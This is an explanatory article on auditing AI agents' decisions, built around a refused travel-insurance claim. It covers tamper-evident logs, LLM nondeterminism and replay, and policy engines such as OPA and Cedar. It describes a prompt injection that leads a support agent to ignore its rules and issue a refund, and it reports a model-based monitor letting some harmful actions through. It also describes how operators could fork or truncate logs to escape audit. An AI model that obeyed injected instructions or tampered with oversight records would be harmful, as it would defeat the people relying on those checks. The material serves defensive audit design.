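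An insurer's log may cover thousands of customers when a court needs only one entry. A *Merkle tree* lets the court check that entry without reading the rest. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains, the *root*. To prove that entry 3 belongs to an eight-entry log, the insurer provides the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines it with the other three values in order, and checks that the result equals the root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes (640 bytes) are enough for a log of a million entries.

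The auditor also needs to know that the root itself is genuine. To make this possible, the insurer can regularly give an outside party a *checkpoint*, usually a signed root. The outside party learns practically nothing about the customers from it but can later confirm which root it received and when. Once the outside party has a root, even the insurer can't change an entry under it without creating a mismatch.

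For a single claim, the customer could be the outside party. If the refusal letter included the hash of entry 6, the customer would hold a commitment to everything up to the handler's approval, at almost no cost to the insurer.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a four-level scale:

- **Level 0:** There is no protection, and anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.
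- **Level 1:** The log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- **Level 2:** A hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** Digital signatures cover entries or batches of entries, so a third party can check them without relying on the original system.

A higher level may lack protections that a lower one has. Level 1 storage that physically prevents deletion protects the newest entries, but a hash chain in an ordinary database doesn't. The scale also doesn't account for who holds the keys. A log that the insurer signs with its own key reaches level 3 even if no outsider has ever received a checkpoint, in which case the insurer could rewrite the log and sign it again.

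### Missing entries at the end

An auditor who replays the chain can detect entries missing from the beginning or middle of the log, but not the newest ones. Suppose that two days after sending the letter, the application found a waiver it had missed and wrote a ninth entry, but nobody acted on it. If someone at the insurer deletes entry 9, the remaining eight still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues' claim that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log is therefore too broad. Nguyen and Husain claim only that their chain reveals edits and deletions from the middle.

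Entries can also disappear by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a program that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead and writes each decision to a hash chain. In one experiment, Shaw crashed a database that confirmed entries before saving them to disk. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the program had already sent out, with at least one lost in every run. Every chain still passed verification. Shaw could detect the losses only because the test software kept its own list of the answers it had received.

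In its normal configuration, Oathpost waits until an entry is safely on disk before it answers, and returns an error if it can't save it. Shaw ran this configuration 70 times, mostly with deliberate faults such as crashes, network failures and full storage. The log contained all 125,112 decisions that the test software received.

Waiting for the disk slows the system down. On Shaw's laptop, writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. The program could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second there for one customer organisation while keeping nearly all response times under half a second. That is probably ample for a claims department but could be too slow for a large fleet of agents. The faults also left 287 entries for decisions that never reached the test software and 4,548 for decisions that arrived after the deadline. An entry in such a log shows that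 the program made a decision, but an auditor needs other evidence that the action took place.

This remedy works against crashes, but Shaw assumes the operator is honest. An insurer that wants to remove entry 9 can still do so before the next checkpoint. In the logs Shaw exported, up to several hundred entries at a time had no checkpoint yet. Sending checkpoints to an outsider more often shortens this window but never eliminates it.

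### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these techniques in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. It writes each of an agent's actions to a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every batch of entries, with 100 entries per batch in the main tests. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's value, so that an auditor can detect a missing batch. The 32-byte result is published on a *blockchain*, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, while the contents of the entries stay with the operator. The recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key, so the operator can open some for an auditor without revealing the rest.

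The researchers tested the prototype by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. They also tried a *fork*, in which the operator produces a second, internally consistent version of events. The table shows how often each kind of tampering was detected.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
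| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain failed to detect tampering at one of the ten positions tested, the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Merkle trees fixed this, but the test favoured them because 10,000 entries divide exactly into batches of 100, so the last entry already belonged to a finished batch with a root. Someone could still delete an entry from an unfinished batch unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker takes over the machine and cuts off the end of the log, an auditor needs a copy from elsewhere to detect it.

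In a fork, the insurer rebuilds its whole chain and signs it again. Both versions pass every internal check, so the auditor has to compare them with something the insurer doesn't control.

### The cost of a protected log

Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event with all its protections on, compared with 20.3 for a plain log. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The paper's measurements show that the 48 microseconds and 512 bytes are totals, although its summary describes them as additions. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was finishing a batch and signing its checkpoint. A production system could send checkpoints in the background.

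Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis extracts the text from the call, scans it for signs of risk and applies the organisation's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed entry to a hash chain, which puts its log at level 3. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, they measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the added delay.

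Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These results measure how well it stops bad actions, not how well its log withstands tampering. The delay covers the whole process, including a network round trip, so signing and chaining take at most that long. Both sets of measurements suggest that a protected log is fast enough for an application like the travel assistant.

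### Blockchains and simpler witnesses

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices, so actual fees could be quite different. Still, cost is unlikely to be the main objection to using the cheaper network.

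A simpler option is a *timestamping authority*, which signs a hash together with the current time. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents through signed permissions, protects its chained log with "qualified" timestamps, a category recognised in EU law. The paper includes an evaluation plan but no results. Another simpler option is a *transparency log*, an append-only public list whose operator issues a receipt for each item. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026) includes one, and its first version advises using several if an organisation is worried that one operator could be compromised.

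The main argument for a blockchain is that the two sides in a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. This could matter if agents from companies in different countries disagree over a transaction. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and acknowledge that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They did not test either alternative. Using a blockchain still requires arranging in advance how an auditor will know which account belongs to the insurer and who will preserve the entries and proofs.

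A timestamping authority signs any hash it receives, so the insurer could timestamp two versions of the same day's log and later show only the one that suits it. But it would have to prepare the false version that same day, before it knew which customers would complain. A public ledger, whether or not it was a blockchain, would expose both versions. For the travel claim, a daily checkpoint with a timestamping authority or the regulator seems good enough, since the insurer and its customer are already subject to the same courts. The auditor should also check that no day is missing.

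### Missing and false entries

None of these measures helps if the application never wrote an entry. If it sent the doctor's letter through a connection that the recorder doesn't monitor, the chain would have no gap. According to an IETF draft that Shaw quotes, "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record. Shaw also notes that the latest revision of Sharif's log format adds signed statements of completeness. These would make it easier to hold an insurer responsible for falsely stating that its log is complete, but they don't prove that it is complete.

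Another draft, the IETF's *Decision Records* (2026), points out that most audit software writes an entry only when something happens, so a permission that nobody uses leaves no trace. If the handler had approved payment but the application never paid, the log might contain neither the approval nor the failure to pay. Recording decisions as well as actions would fill this gap.

Other parties' records can reveal missing entries. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, the user's software, the agent and any outside services each record their own part of a transaction under a shared identifier. The mail service would then have an entry for the customer's letter even if the insurer had none. According to the first version of the draft, this check fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. The architecture is also some way from becoming a standard. Kühlewind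 (2026) requested an IETF session on the subject in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but the IETF declined the request in July 2026. Shaw wrote in November that there was still no working group.

A false entry is harder to deal with, because the chain preserves it just as it preserves a true one. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker takes full control of the machine. The same applies if the insurer changes the recorder to write "approved" when no handler has approved anything.

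*Remote attestation* is a partial remedy. Protected hardware hashes the recording software and signs the hash with a key that the machine's owner can't extract. An auditor can compare this hash with that of a published version that experts have inspected, and the two would differ if the recorder had been modified. Attestation could also expose a gateway altered to leave out certain calls. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave attestation for future work and note that an attacker with a compromised attestation key, or a route around the gateway, could still defeat it.

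Attestation is only as reliable as the source of its report. Nguyen and Husain simulated attacks in which someone secretly replaced an agent's model. Their system stopped every attack when it used attestation to compare the running model with the approved one, and none without it. In the software they released, however, the report comes from the machine that runs the agent, so an attacker who controls that machine can falsify it. If the insurer is under suspicion, the auditor needs a report that the insurer couldn't have written.

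Even an honest, attested recorder can only store what reaches it. Suppose the scanner, rather than an employee, had dropped the word "no" from the doctor's letter. Entry 3 would contain the wrong text from the start, with a correct hash, a valid signature and a checkpoint that same evening. All the integrity checks would pass, because they establish that the record is unchanged, not that it is true or complete. The auditor would have to compare entry 3 with the original letter to find the mistake.

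## Can a recorded decision be run again?

Even if a log passes every integrity check, the application might not reach the same result a second time. *Replay* means running a recorded decision again, wholly or in part, from its stored inputs. A supplier that promises "replayable" decisions may mean any of three things.

| Kind of replay | What runs | What a match supports | In the travel claim |
|---|---|---|---|
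| Code replay | The ordinary code, with the model's recorded outputs put back in | The code turns those outputs into the recorded outcome | Does the label "pre-existing", with no waiver, lead to a refusal? |
| Exact rerun | The model, once | The recorded text came from that model, input and settings | Does the model write the same letter to the customer, word for word? |
| Repeated reruns | The model, many times | The outcome is typical or unusual for that input | How often does the model label the illness pre-existing? |

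### Code replay

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, record an agent each time it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. During replay, their software returns the stored outputs instead of making the calls. They replayed six small agents 20 times each and got identical runs with no model calls. The agents used simulated models, but a real model's randomness can't affect a replay that never calls it.

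With the travel claim, an auditor could put the label back in and check that the refusal follows. If it doesn't, the code may have changed, or the original run may have depended on something nobody recorded, such as the system clock. The replay software has to report such a mismatch rather than work around it. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which has a strict mode that compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. ActiveGraph's default mode makes a new model call wherever a request has changed, which is useful to a developer but could leave an auditor with a mixture of old and new evidence.

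Code replay can also test a repair. In one of Chawla and Koul's incidents, a trading agent received a request worth about $1,000 but sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. They ran the corrected trading tool on the model's recorded request and confirmed that it blocked the sale. Replaying the tool's recorded output would not have tested the repair, because it would have returned the old result regardless of the new code. An insurer could test a repaired waiver search on old claims the same way.

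To replay a recorded decision, an auditor needs to know how the files fit together. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records of AI agents developing financial strategies. An AI auditor could replay all 44 decisions when the files were organised by stage and linked, but none when the same files were in no particular order. A patient human might have managed to replay some from the unordered files.

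Code replay takes the label as given. To find out whether the model would produce it again, someone has to run the model.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called *temperature* controls this randomness. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same text, but in practice the text often differs between runs.

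The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits (*floating-point* numbers) and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but a model performs billions of additions.

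The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*. With a large batch, each core of the chip can work through a whole sum from left to right, which gives 1,000 in the example. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum between cores. One core takes the 1,000, another adds the two 4s, and the combined total is 1,010. The numbers behind one customer's label can depend on how many other requests reached the server at the same moment.

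*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, says that nearly all model services give varying results at temperature zero mainly because the result of a request depends on the batch in which the server processes it. Running the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical results every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. The server's output is predictable given the whole batch, but a user knows only their own request.

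The company then asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company replaced the routines with ones that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

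A tiny numerical difference changes the text only if two tokens have nearly equal scores. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, traced one such case to the 280th token, where a score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and another token overtook it. The server was handling only one request at the time, so batch size isn't the only source of variation. In this case, the variation came from a standard routine for one part of the computation. After one token changes, the model continues from different text, and the two versions usually diverge further.

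*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the variation in token probabilities directly, using four models. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Rounding is therefore unlikely to flip a label that the model gives with near certainty. If the insurer had stored the label's probability, an auditor could see whether this was a borderline case, at least if the model gave the label without writing out its reasoning first.

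Most differences in wording don't affect the outcome, but some do. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33, or 2.5%. Overall accuracy stayed near 94%, so an insurer that monitored only average accuracy would not notice that some results depended on server load.

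### Making a model repeat itself exactly

The most direct remedy is *batch-invariant* computation, which adds up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's replacement routines work this way, and vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models on servers, now have modes based on the same idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains that SGLang can also repeat random choices if each request includes a seed. It recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because every request slows down when the software can't choose the fastest method for each batch.

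*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lets the model generate text at full speed and checks it afterwards. It runs the model again over a fixed number of recent tokens, in a computation whose shape never changes. If a token differs, the software keeps the text before it, replaces it with the token from the check, and continues from there. It checks only the requests that need reproducible output. In a test where one request out of 11 needed it, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced the server's output from 931 tokens a second to 415, while LLM-42 reduced it to 911.

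BlockLock fixes the shape of the batch instead. It keeps the number of requests constant and gives the protected request a row of fixed width, padded where necessary, so the chip performs the same additions whatever the neighbouring requests contain. Qi and colleagues reran requests with different neighbours and compared the texts in pairs. Ordinary batching produced identical text in 52.59% of pairs, and BlockLock did so in all of them. *CoRun* (2026) also relies on fixed shapes, but in Qi and colleagues' tests, a version of it that read each prompt separately took about three times as long as ordinary batching.

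Detent keeps the fast routines but fixes in advance the choices between them that would otherwise depend on the batch.

| Remedy | Measured cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant routines | Thinking Machines Lab: 42 to 55 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS: 34% slower on average | Every request slows down |
| LLM-42 | Gond and colleagues: up to 11% of tokens generated again when all requests need checking | The cost grows with the share of requests that need checking |
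| BlockLock | Qi and colleagues: 0.5–0.8% slower in PyTorch and 5.4–6.9% in vLLM on standard tests, but 43.5% in one other workload | The batch size and hardware must stay the same, and the tests covered only models that use all their parameters for every token |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues: 4–17% longer per token | Settings tuned for one kind of traffic can be slow for another |

These figures come from different models, hardware and baselines, so they don't give a reliable ranking. Xin and colleagues made one direct comparison, between Detent and their own adaptation of LLM-42. LLM-42 took 15–20% longer even when only 2% of requests needed reproducible output. For large jobs with long documents, however, it was slightly faster as long as no more than a fifth of requests needed checking. Speed is becoming a weaker reason not to offer exact reruns, but whoever runs the server has to install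 these fixes, so an insurer that rents a model from a supplier can only ask for them.

An organisation that relies on a deterministic mode should test it. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if the same model, set-up, prompt and random state always produce the same scores, down to the last bit. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang in two configurations each. With a small Llama model, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With a small Gemma model, all four failed some comparisons in every category. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons and has a machine-checked proof covering much of its design, but it is slower than the ordinary modes.

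### What an exact rerun can prove

If the model reproduces the travel insurer's letter to the customer word for word, that is strong evidence that the recorded text came from the recorded model and input. Reproducing only the label "pre-existing" is much weaker evidence, because many other models would produce it too. Neither result shows that the answer was correct.

A mismatch means little unless the original run was also deterministic. If the insurer switches on a deterministic mode after the customer complains, every rerun will give the same answer, but that answer may differ from the original, which was computed by adding the numbers in a different order. The insurer has to switch the mode on before the claim arrives and record the settings.

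*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a recorded text without reproducing it exactly. An auditor runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and the recorded text, and compares each recorded token with the one the copy would have generated at that position using the same random seed. Since the copy always continues from the recorded text, one mismatch doesn't carry over into later comparisons. More than 98% of tokens matched when the service had used the right model and settings. The method could also detect, within 300 tokens, that a service had substituted a compressed version of the model. A one-word label is too short for this test, but the letter to the customer, or the labels from a few hundred claims, might be enough. The auditor also needs a copy of the model, which suppliers of closed models don't normally provide.

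### Reading the doctor's letter 100 times

Suppose an auditor gives the model the stored text of the doctor's letter 100 times, with the original instructions, model version and settings, including random sampling. The model labels the illness pre-existing 93 times. If the reruns are independent, a 95% confidence interval for how often the model gives that label under these conditions runs from about 86% to 97%.

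The original label was therefore typical for this model and this text, so neither the customer nor the insurer can plausibly dismiss the refusal as a fluke. However, about one in 14 identical claims would get a different label. An insurer might reasonably decide that claims whose labels can vary like this need a handler who reads the letter from scratch.

The result does not mean there is a 93% chance that the illness was pre-existing, because the model may misread the letter in the same way nearly every time. If the scanner dropped a word, all 100 reruns started from the wrong text. The figure also doesn't show why the model chose the label, or whether any reasons it gave were the real ones. It isn't the chance of a refusal either, since that also depended on the waiver and the handler.

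A single rerun would have been a poor substitute because it would have contradicted the record 7% of the time, even if the record was genuine. Three reruns would all have agreed with the record about 80% of the time, hiding the instability. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) makes the same point with a system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs of this system all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs all agree in only 43%. A claim that a decision "always came out the same" therefore means little without the number of runs.

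Whether a rerun of an agent matches the original also depends on what the auditor compares. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial tasks. On one task, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, a record contained a negative trade price and all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one of them called the tool that alerts a human. Some matching decisions may not have been the agent's own. When the test software couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's answer, it entered a default, which for this task was also "quarantine", and an auditor can't tell from the logs whether a given "quarantine" was the agent's decision or the default.

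Mandl, Mandl and Häusl suggest comparing only the properties that later steps use (*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, 2026). Two rereadings with different wording but the same label are equivalent for the refusal itself, because the rule uses only the label. They would not be equivalent if the handler also read the model's summary.

### Changing one step and running on

Repeated reruns show how stable an outcome is. If an agent took many steps to reach it, an inspector will usually also want to know which step caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes an experiment to find out. The software restores the exact state before one step, including the instructions, available tools and all earlier messages. It then changes that step, lets the agent continue many times, and compares the outcomes with the original. The change can be a new choice by the same model, a forced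 action, a different tool result, an edited history or a different model.

In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, decides to give the refund, makes the payment and sends the customer a friendly message. The error is in the decision, one step before the payment. Asking another language model to read the trace and identify the faulty step is unreliable. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for this task.

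Choosing again at an early step means choosing again at every later step too, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the last step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by a statistically detectable amount, and the agent is committed after that step.

This rule can't divide the blame when two steps cause a failure only together. Shah uses the *Shapley value* for such cases, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every combination of the other steps being held fixed or chosen again.

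Shah tested both methods on artificial runs with a known cause. The first method correctly identified the middle step of a three-step run as the cause. In the second test, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both failed. Shah's figures correspond to a 0.3 chance that a freshly chosen step fails. The outcome is always bad when both failures are held fixed, and bad with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when both steps are chosen afresh. The two failures together therefore raise the probability of a bad outcome by 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a fair split gives each step 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with roughly zero for an irrelevant third step and a total of 0.909. The calculation therefore works when the answer is known, but Shah does not report how often it finds the right step in real agents, whose failures rarely have a known cause.

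In the travel claim, a fresh choice at step 3 changes the label seven times in 100, and the only later step that uses the model is drafting the letter, which happens after the decision. By Shah's rule, step 3 would therefore be the step that mattered. But the result depends on the number of reruns. With only ten, there is a 48% chance that the label would never change, and the auditor might conclude that no step mattered.

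Making a fresh choice from the same input also can't reveal a fault in that input. Suppose the auditor finds the paper letter and sees that the scanner had turned "no earlier episodes" into "earlier episodes". The auditor corrects the text, reruns step 3 another 100 times, and gets "pre-existing" only four times. The fall from 93 to 4 is good evidence that the missing word led to the label, which neither figure could establish alone.

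Rerunning the decision still doesn't show what would have happened to the claim. With a different label, the handler would have received a different recommendation, and there is no record of what they would have done with it. The auditor can ask, but the handler now knows about the complaint, which may affect their answer.

### Retired models, changed tools and irreversible actions

All these reruns need the original model, but a supplier can retire a hosted model or change the software around it without changing its name. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) treats a rerun on a hosted service as a new experiment rather than a reproduction, because providers' systems drift. Some changes are accidental. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that often kept the model from choosing the most likely token and went unnoticed for weeks. If the insurer's label was produced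 during such a fault, a rerun after the repair could make the label look inexplicable.

An auditor can detect some substitutions from outside. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by asking them trivial questions many times and comparing the distribution of their one-token answers. If the insurer had run such a test in the week of the refusal, an auditor could repeat it to see whether the service still behaved like the same model. The test would reveal a change but wouldn't bring back the old model. An insurer that needs reruns years later could use a model with downloadable parameters, store them with the software, and keep access to the same type of chip.

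Documents and tools change too. The insurer may have updated its wording, and the customer database may now contain a waiver that wasn't there in the spring. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent queries today's tools, from a controlled replay, in which it gets stored or simulated responses. Only a controlled replay can test how the agent behaves with the original information. But during the replay the agent may make a query it didn't make the first time, for which there is no stored response. The auditor needs a rule for this in advance, such as stopping the replay, because an invented response would contaminate the result.

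Privacy measures can also change the result of a rerun. Chronicle removes secrets and personal data before it stores anything. That is sensible for software tests, but a doctor's letter without its dates is a different input, and a model may well label it differently.

Finally, some actions are not safe to repeat. A careless replay of the travel claim would send the customer a second refusal. Chawla and Koul recommend running destructive tools in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment where actions have no outside effects. For the travel claim, a substitute mail service could accept the letter and return the recorded receipt without sending anything. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools and do not cover real side effects. If a tool changes its simulated environment, the auditor has to reset it before each run, or the next run will start from the state the previous one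 left.

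## Why did a written policy produce this outcome?

Rerunning the model shows how often it labels the illness pre-existing, but not why that label led to the refusal of the 1,840-euro claim. The refusal came from a written rule applied to the label. Such rules are much easier to explain than models because an auditor can read the rule, run it on the recorded facts and expect the same answer every time.

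### How a policy engine works

A *policy engine* is a program that applies written rules to structured input and returns a decision. In the travel claim, the application would send the engine a few named facts, such as the label and the result of the waiver search. The engine would apply the current version of the rules and return "refuse", and the application would act on that. The insurer keeps the rules in separate files with their own version numbers, so it can change and test them without rewriting the application.

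Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine with its own rule language, Rego. In Rego, the insurer's rule takes a few lines:

```
default outcome := "continue"

outcome := "refuse" if {
    input.illness == "pre-existing"
    not input.waiver
}
```

The first line continues the assessment when no other rule applies. The other lines return "refuse" if the label is "pre-existing" and the input shows no waiver.

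OPA can keep a record of each decision. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists the possible fields, and for the travel claim the main ones might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | In the travel claim |
|---|---|---|
| `decision_id` | A unique identifier for the decision | 4ca6… |
| `labels` | The copy of OPA that answered, with its version | v1.19.0 |
| `bundles.revision` | The version of the rules | claims-rules-31 |
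| `path` | The question that the application asked | claims/outcome |
| `input` | The facts that the application supplied | illness: "pre-existing"; waiver: false; amount: 1840 |
| `result` | The answer | "refuse" |
| `timestamp` | The time of the decision | 12 May, 10:42 |
| `ids` | The rules that applied, if their authors gave them identifiers | exclusion-4.2 |
| `nd_builtin_cache` | Answers that the rules fetched from outside during evaluation | Empty |
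| `erased`, `masked` | Fields that OPA removed or overwrote before sending the record | The customer's name |

To evaluate the decision again, an auditor needs the input, the path, the rules, the engine version and any outside answers. The auditor can then compare the new result with the recorded one. The record contains the revision number of the rules but not the rules themselves, so the insurer has to keep every old version. If the record is complete and the results still differ, something is wrong with the record or the software.

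### What masking and outside data take away

Suppose the rule itself had queried the waiver database. The same query may return a different result next month, so OPA can store the original result in `nd_builtin_cache` for replay. But if this field makes a record exceed the upload limit, OPA drops the field and sends the rest, so the auditor can no longer repeat the evaluation exactly.

Masking can do more damage, because the re-evaluation may still run and return a wrong answer. The label is medical information, so a careful insurer might erase it from the log. The condition `input.illness == "pre-existing"` would then fail, and the rerun would return "continue" for a claim that the insurer refused. The opposite error can occur if the insurer erases the waiver field for a different customer who had a waiver. Rego treats a missing value here like a false one, so `not input.waiver` would hold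 and the rerun would return "refuse". An auditor should therefore check the `erased` and `masked` lists first. They show which fields changed but not their original contents, so the insurer needs a restricted store with the full input.

Some decisions may leave no record. An organisation can configure Open Policy Agent (OPA) to drop categories of records, and one example in its documentation discards the records of allowed requests. OPA also discards records above a rate limit, if the organisation has set one. An insurer that logged only refusals could still explain this refusal, but an auditor couldn't compare it with similar claims that the insurer paid.

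### Three explanations of the refusal

The rule supports three kinds of explanation, each useful to different people.

The label was "pre-existing" and the input showed no waiver. Together, these two facts were enough for a refusal, though neither would have been enough alone. The amount, the destination and the customer's age made no difference because the rule doesn't mention them. Early rule-based systems could give the same kind of explanation. They could justify a tax cut, for example, by listing its preconditions and reporting that current conditions met them.

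A *counterfactual explanation* gives the values that led to a decision and other values that would have led to a different one, with everything else unchanged. For example, the rule would not have refused the claim if a waiver had been on file. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it denied a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Ideally, the explanation changes as little as possible, which the paper calls the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy.

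Wachter and colleagues wanted to explain decisions without describing a model's internal logic, which may involve millions of variables. With a short rule, an auditor can find the counterfactuals by trying every combination:

| Label | Waiver on file? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-existing | No | Refuse |
| Pre-existing | Yes | Continue |
| New illness | No | Continue |
| New illness | Yes | Continue |

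Either a waiver or a different label would reverse the refusal on its own. Wachter and colleagues advise that several counterfactuals can be more helpful than just the closest one, partly because people can change some facts and not others. They also distinguish three purposes for counterfactuals: understanding a decision, contesting it, and getting a better result next time. A customer who thinks the illness was new will want to contest the label, while someone planning another trip would rather know that they can ask for a waiver before they leave.

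The insurer should run all its rules on the changed facts before it tells the customer what would have happened. A counterfactual from one rule doesn't guarantee a payment, because with a waiver, another rule might still have capped the medical costs.

If the rule's identifier points to clause 4.2 of the insurance wording, the insurer can cite that clause in its letter as the basis for the refusal, and the customer can check whether the code matches it. Suppose clause 4.2 excludes only illnesses that a doctor treated in the two years before the cover began, but the code has no time limit. The code is then stricter than the wording the customer agreed to, so the refusal could be wrong even if the engine evaluated the rule correctly.

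### Refusal by default

The insurer's OPA rule lets a claim continue unless a rule refuses it, whereas many access rules do the reverse. AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may do what, and uses it to control agents' tool calls. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it.

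Suppose the insurer's agent tries to send the doctor's letter to a translation service. One rule permits sending medical documents to the claims system, and another to the insurer's medical adviser. Neither covers the translation service, so Cedar denies the request. There is no provision to cite for the denial, because it happened only because no rule permitted the action. To verify this, an auditor needs every rule in force at the time and has to find an unmet condition in each rule that grants permission. The smallest change that would reverse the outcome may also be to the rules, such as a new entry on a list of approved services, rather than to the facts of the case.

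A denial by default doesn't show whether anyone considered the question. The insurer may have rejected the translation service after a security review, or nobody may have thought about translation. An explicit rule forbidding the service would preserve the reason for a deliberate rejection.

### The model's label inside the rule

The three explanations fully account for what the rule did, but not for the refusal. The amount came from the customer's form, the waiver result came from a database, and "pre-existing" came from the model. The engine treats all three as facts. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal for signed records of agents' work, points out that an engine compares existing fields and does not create them.

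The record therefore doesn't support a letter that says "we refused your claim because your illness was pre-existing." It shows only that the insurer refused the claim because its model labelled the illness pre-existing and no waiver was found. Wachter and colleagues similarly note that counterfactuals describe what a decision-maker believes, which need not be true. "With a different label, the rule would not have led to a refusal" is true even if the label is nonsense. The customer also can't learn from it what would have had to be different in the doctor's letter.

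The insurer can at least record the origin of each fact, so that an auditor can see which facts came from a model, and from which version. It could also make the rule depend on the origin, for example by requiring a handler to confirm any label from a model before the engine may return "refuse".

### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

The insurer could have put the same rule in the model's instructions, telling it to refuse claims for pre-existing illness unless a waiver exists. The model would then read the letter and the waiver result and write "refuse" itself. A log would show that the instructions contained the rule and that the answer was consistent with it, but not that the rule produced the answer. The model might have based its answer on something else in the letter, and it might not follow the rule in the next claim.

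Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Tether*, using recorded runs of coding agents. Their policy engine stopped all 344 runs that contained a harmful action. They also gave the rules as text to Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a model reviews each command before it runs. Auto Mode stopped 307 of the 344, or 89.2%. The model sometimes allowed connections to network addresses that were not on the rules' approved list, and it could reach different verdicts on the same run. But it stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) than the engine did (4.7%).

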